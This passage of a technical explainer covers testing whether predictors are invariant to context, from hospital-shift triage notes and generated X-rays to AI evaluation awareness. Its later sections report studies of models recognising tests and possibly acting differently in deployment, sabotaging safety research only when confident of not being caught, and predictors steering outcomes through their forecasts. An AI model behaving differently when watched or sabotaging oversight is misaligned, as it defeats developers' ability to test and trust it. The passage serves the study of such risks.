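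7. **Try the test on simulated data.** Replace the real shifts with shifts drawn from the estimated P(C | S), so that independence holds by construction, and repeat the whole analysis many times. If it rejects much more than 5% of the time, improve the regressions or choose another test. Then alter the marks to create a gap equal to the tolerance, and count how often the analysis certifies the model anyway. Both checks depend on the estimate of P(C | S), so they can miss errors in it.

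8. **Compare every pair of contexts.** A hospital with morning, afternoon, evening and night shifts has six pairs. Testing each at the 5% level could give a chance of up to 30% that at least one rejects falsely, so an auditor who wants to refute invariance should divide the 5% by six. Shah and Peters offer a less conservative alternative, which compares the largest of several T statistics with simulated values of that maximum. To certify the model, all six intervals must lie within the tolerance at every severity, and no correction is necessary. Merging the morning and afternoon into one "day" shift could hide a difference between them.

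9. **Report the gaps.** For each severity and pair of shifts, give the estimated gap, its interval, the tolerance and the number of patients. A p-value alone does not show whether a model passed because its gap was small or because the file was.

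## Checking a predictor by changing the context directly

An auditor who has the model itself, and not only a file of its past marks, can run it on any text. To learn whether the shift changed a patient's mark, the auditor lacks only the note that the same patient would have had on the other shift. There are three ways to get a substitute for it:

| Method | What it can test | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
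| Edit the shift label in the note | Whether the label affects each mark while the rest of the note stays the same | To say anything about invariance, that the shift changes only the label |
| Generate the other shift's note | Almost-sure invariance, and the flip rate | That the generated note is the one this patient would have had |
| Randomise the shift before anyone writes the note | Interventional invariance, marginal and conditional | That chance alone decides the shift, and that the trial does not change how doctors write |

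### Editing the label

Suppose each note has a heading that gives the shift. The auditor changes "night" to "day", runs the model again and compares the marks. A model that ignores the heading but reacts to the way tired doctors write will pass, because the edit doesn't change the wording of the note itself.

An invariant model can also fail this check. The earlier model uses only the difference between a note's length and the shift's average, which was 120 words by day and 80 at night. If the model takes the shift from the heading, a 100-word night note counts as 20 words above average. If the auditor then changes only the heading, from night to day, the same note counts as 20 words below average, and its mark may flip.

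Editing the label gives the true counterfactual only if the context changes nothing else. That condition held in the 2021 experiment with artificial suffixes, where the researchers themselves had added the context to finished reviews.

### Rewriting the whole text

A language model can rewrite a night doctor's note as a day doctor might have written it. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that such a rewrite may change more than the intended aspect of the text, and recommends validating it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a language model judges each rewrite, and automatic checks confirm, for example, that the gender markers match the intended edit and that the length is 0.75 to 1.3 times the original. Checks like these could miss a change in tone.

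Even an edit that changes only the context variable can mislead, because almost any rewording affects a model's answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model they tested changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender. They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they reanalysed a study of triage questions this way, only 5 of 120 tests of gender and style edits were significant. The tests used only 100 patient descriptions, so they could have missed real effects.

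This comparison shows whether a model is more sensitive to gender than to wording in general. In the hospital's case, though, wording is one of the things the shift changes. If a mark flips because the night doctor phrased the same symptoms differently, the shift has changed the mark, and subtracting a paraphrase baseline would hide that. A better baseline is to have the language model rewrite night notes as night notes, which shows how many flips come from the rewriting alone.

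Counting flips can also miss small effects on a numerical score. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies of professors and nurses from male to female, one model's log-odds for "professor" fell by about 0.5. The edit flipped the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the scores were usually far from the decision threshold.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for the side effects of rewriting by doing it twice. They study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Let Re(x, c) be the rewrite of text x for context c. For a night note x, their estimate of the effect of the night shift on a score f would be

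f(Re(Re(x, day), night)) − f(Re(x, day)).

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so a side effect common to both, such as corrected spelling, cancels out.

To test the method, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. The rewriter corrected typos without being told to. One misspelled review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. Comparing those two scores would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites showed no effect. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near the expected value of zero however many typos they added, while the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero as they added more.

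Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution in both directions and contribute a separate term to the score. A yes-or-no mark will usually violate the second condition, because whether better spelling pushes a note over the threshold depends on the rest of the note. The method also estimates an average effect, so it can miss flips in opposite directions because they cancel out.

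### Generated X-rays

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* generates counterfactual chest X-rays. The context is the patient's self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), and the predictors are classifiers for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. The method has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses each X-ray into a list of numbers.
2. A second network changes these numbers so that they carry as little information about race as possible.
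3. A diffusion model, which builds images by gradually removing noise, uses the changed numbers to generate a version of the X-ray for each racial group.
4. The classifier under audit reads all the versions, and a paired t-test checks whether its predictions depend on the group.

The researchers first tried the method on 1,000 classifiers with simulated data, for which they could calculate the true counterfactuals. They then audited 100 classifiers on each of two public X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They counted a classifier as biased if changing the attribute altered its expected prediction in more than 20% of cases.

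| Data | Biased classifiers rejected | Least biased classifiers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

Tests of demographic parity and of equal true-positive rates followed the degree of bias much less closely. The paper calls the last column a false-alarm rate, but some of these classifiers may still respond to race in up to a fifth of cases, so some rejections may be correct. The simulated results are the strongest evidence. For the X-rays, the researchers had to calculate the degree of bias from the generator's own representation, so an error in the generator could distort both the test and the measure of bias used to judge it.

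As printed, the paper's formula for the test statistic also compares a term for one group with the sum over all groups, so a classifier that finds the disease in every image would violate it even though its predictions never change. A t-test on the plain differences between versions would avoid this but could miss changes in opposite directions, because they cancel out. An auditor with paired images can avoid both problems by counting how many predictions change.

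According to the paper, the generator could fail by leaving traces of race in the representation or by adding marks that a classifier mistakes for disease. Either failure could lead the test to reject a fair classifier or accept an unfair one.

To check for traces of race, the researchers used a network that could distinguish two racial groups in real X-rays almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. After the generator converted one group's images to resemble the other's, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.59. To check for marks the generator had added, they trained networks to tell real images from generated ones, and these networks reached an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58. This second check used only healthy patients, so it does not show whether the generator preserves signs of disease in sick patients.

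### What a generator has to assume

A generator trained on observational records still requires ignorability. Suppose night patients are sicker, and a developer trains a note generator so that the information it keeps from the original note is independent of the shift. Because severity is associated with the shift, the generator has to discard information about severity and replace it with what is typical of the target shift. Its day version of a severe patient's night note may then describe a milder illness, and a predictor that responds only to severity would appear to respond to the shift. Training the generator separately at each severity solves this if severity is the only common cause. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) similarly warns that its results depend on the assumed causal model and that hidden confounding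 may leave some bias.

Realistic notes are also not enough to measure flips, because a generator could produce day notes with exactly the right distribution and still match them to the wrong patients. The earlier example of note lengths had the same difficulty, since an auditor can't learn the correlation between a patient's day and night notes from any file. The measured flip rate therefore depends partly on how the generator pairs notes. If the distributions are right, the average marks still test interventional invariance. A conclusion about individual patients also needs an argument for the pairing, for example that the night template changes certain abbreviations and nothing else.

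### Randomising the shift

The hospital needs no generator if it randomly assigns patients to shifts before anyone writes their notes. Randomisation makes ignorability and positivity true by design, so comparing urgent rates between shifts tests interventional invariance, overall and at each severity. The result covers only patients the hospital can randomise, which excludes severely ill patients who cannot wait for a later shift. Each patient still has only one note, so the hospital can bound the flip rate but not measure it.

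To compare the model's marks for the same patient, the hospital could record consultations and ask a day doctor and a night doctor each to write a note from the same recording. The model might mark the two notes differently for 12% of patients. Because any two doctors write differently, the hospital would also need pairs of notes written by two day doctors from the same recording. If the marks on those pairs differ for 11% of patients, most of the disagreement comes from the change of doctor rather than the time of day. This design assumes that doctors write from a recording as they would with the patient in front of them.

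### Tests and real use

The same question arises for AI models when the context is whether they are in a test or in real use. Developers test models to predict how they will behave after release, and those predictions can fail if a model behaves differently in tests. Here the input X is everything the model reads, including its instructions and tool results, Ŷ is what the model does, and S describes the task.

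As with the severe patients who come at night, a difference in the tasks can look like an effect of the context. A model that treats sensitive requests the same way everywhere will refuse more often in tests if tests contain more of them. Adjusting for sensitivity would remove this gap, but logs of tests and real use rarely meet the assumptions that adjustment requires. Testers often design tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so sensitive test requests may be more provocative than sensitive real ones in unrecorded ways, which would violate ignorability. Positivity can also fail, because some test scenarios, such as an opportunity to sabotage safety research, may never have come up in real use, and some real situations, such as months of work with one customer, may not appear in any test.

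Testers can edit the label by stating in the model's instructions that the model is in real use. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), this does not reliably convince models, because the style of a prompt can outweigh the statement. A model that behaves the same with and without the statement may have taken both versions for a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) instead keeps the task's meaning constant and varies how the prompt frames it, with 2,587 pairs of prompts for one model and five levels of framing for 35 models.

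### Separating the task from the environment

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two reasons why a model might recognise a test. The task may be unusual, or the environment may be unrealistic, for example because the user's messages or the tools' responses look fake. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and wanted to know whether models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 from before its release. To separate task from environment, they collected three kinds of transcript:

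- **Real task, real environment:** the institute's own use of Claude Code, a coding assistant.
- **Real task, simulated environment:** a language model summarised the tasks from those transcripts, and the models worked on them again while another model played the user and the tools.
- **Sabotage task, simulated environment:** the models worked on research tasks that gave them opportunities for sabotage.

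They then gave the three Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. When both transcripts in a pair involved real tasks, most models did worse than chance. The best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at picking out the sabotage tasks, and often gave the high stakes as their reason.

These results concern whether models recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may still behave as it would in real use. If no classifier could tell the transcripts apart, behaviour could not differ between them, because the transcripts include the behaviour. But three models' answers do not show that no classifier could tell them apart. Accuracy reliably below 50% would even be evidence of a detectable difference, because reversing the answers would bring accuracy reliably above 50%.

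Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not make a test unrepresentative, because the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use. The suspicion would then depend on S and not on C. This is a good argument if the simulated environment is as convincing for sabotage tasks as for ordinary coding. The institute had no real sabotage tasks to check this against, so the comparison lacks overlap for the tasks that matter most. It found no confirmed sabotage, but it cautions that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident that it won't be caught.

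With users' consent, a developer could get stronger evidence about the environment by randomly assigning each new task to the real environment or a simulated copy. This would cover the tasks people actually bring, but probably not rare and dangerous ones.

### What evaluation alone cannot identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a formal limit on what tests can show. An evaluation E reveals the model's behaviour on a finite set of interaction histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ describes how the model behaves after every possible history, and this behaviour may depend on a signal Z that is correlated with the evaluation. The theorem has three assumptions:

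1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on H_E.
2. Some hypotheses let behaviour depend on Z.
3. Two hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on H_E but differ elsewhere.

No test based on E can then distinguish θ from θ′. The probability of any history is the product of the evaluator's probabilities for each input and the model's probabilities for each action, averaged over Z. The evaluator's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, and by assumption 3, so are the model's. Every possible set of results therefore has the same probability under θ and θ′.

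Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In evaluation the bridge always has guardrails, but in deployment it has them only half the time. One agent is always careful, while the other takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. Across 100,000 runs in each setting, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time in evaluation and the risky one 0.008%, but in deployment the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48.4%.

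The theorem is correct, but assumption 3, that the hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator can see, already contains most of the conclusion. The proof does not need assumption 2, so the result would also hold for a model that cannot recognise tests but behaves badly on some input that nobody tried. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility, and notes that such pairs of hypotheses exist because evaluation is finite.

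The theorem describes an extreme failure of positivity, in which the evaluator has data from only one context. Anyone with deployment records would notice the reckless agent, unless they adjusted for the guardrails. Adjusting would repeat the earlier mistake of conditioning on the input, because both agents are safe in either context when guardrails are present, and there are no evaluation runs without guardrails to compare.

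A further result limits how much behaviour can differ. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the context and everything the model observes. It is zero if the observations reveal nothing about the context. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any behaviour differs between them by at most

√(2I).

With I = 0.005, for example, the frequency of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two contexts. A model within this bound could still do something disastrous in one real case in a thousand and never in tests. The bound is also of little use when the tasks themselves reveal that they are tests, because I is then larger and the bound reaches 100 percentage points at I = 0.5.

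An experiment in the same paper shows how much the result of editing a context label can depend on the wording. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to output one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. With the original instructions, the model gave the correct label on every new prompt. With reworded instructions, it gave the evaluation label in 458 of 1,440 evaluation cases (32%) and 501 of 1,440 deployment cases (35%), and almost never gave the deployment label. An auditor who tried only the reworded instructions could have concluded that the model ignored the context.

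### Consequence-invariance

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, study a different kind of invariance. They propose an AI that estimates the probability of statements and has no preference about what its answers bring about. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question about the probability of y given x,

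Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The ideal predictor, which updates the prior on the data by Bayes' rule, has this property. The data lie in the past, so σ does not affect them, and σ preserves the prior probabilities used to compute the answers.

In one of their examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast influences the direction, so a predictor could steer the number through its forecasts. Swapping left and right is a valid σ here, so if the predictor gives a 70% chance of a step right from position 3, it must give a 70% chance of a step left from −3. It cannot steer the number towards 5 from every position, because it would have to favour steps to the right from both 3 and −3. It could still steer towards 0, which stays in place when left and right swap.

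Bengio and colleagues describe consequence-invariance as a specification "rather than a practical black-box test", because showing a violation requires a symmetry that moves the relevant events. In the example, an auditor who knows the symmetry can still test the property by asking about 3 and −3, and a mismatch refutes it. For a predictor of real events, though, nobody knows how to write a relabelling that preserves the prior probability of everything the predictor might consider.

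Even with a known symmetry, the result would be hard to interpret. Ordinary errors are rarely symmetric, so a mismatch may not mean that the predictor is steering anything. Bengio and colleagues also expect predictors to violate the property during training. A predictor can pass without being useful, for example by giving every question the same probability.

Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. An auditor could look for such rewards in the training code, much as a developer can confirm that a Level 1 predictor uses only unaffected variables. This guarantee is weaker because training without such rewards can still produce a predictor that is not consequence-invariant, whereas a Level 1 predictor is invariant whatever it learns. They have to argue separately that dangerous predictors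 are rare and that training does not favour them. They also do not specify exactly how the ban on such rewards relates to the formal symmetry.
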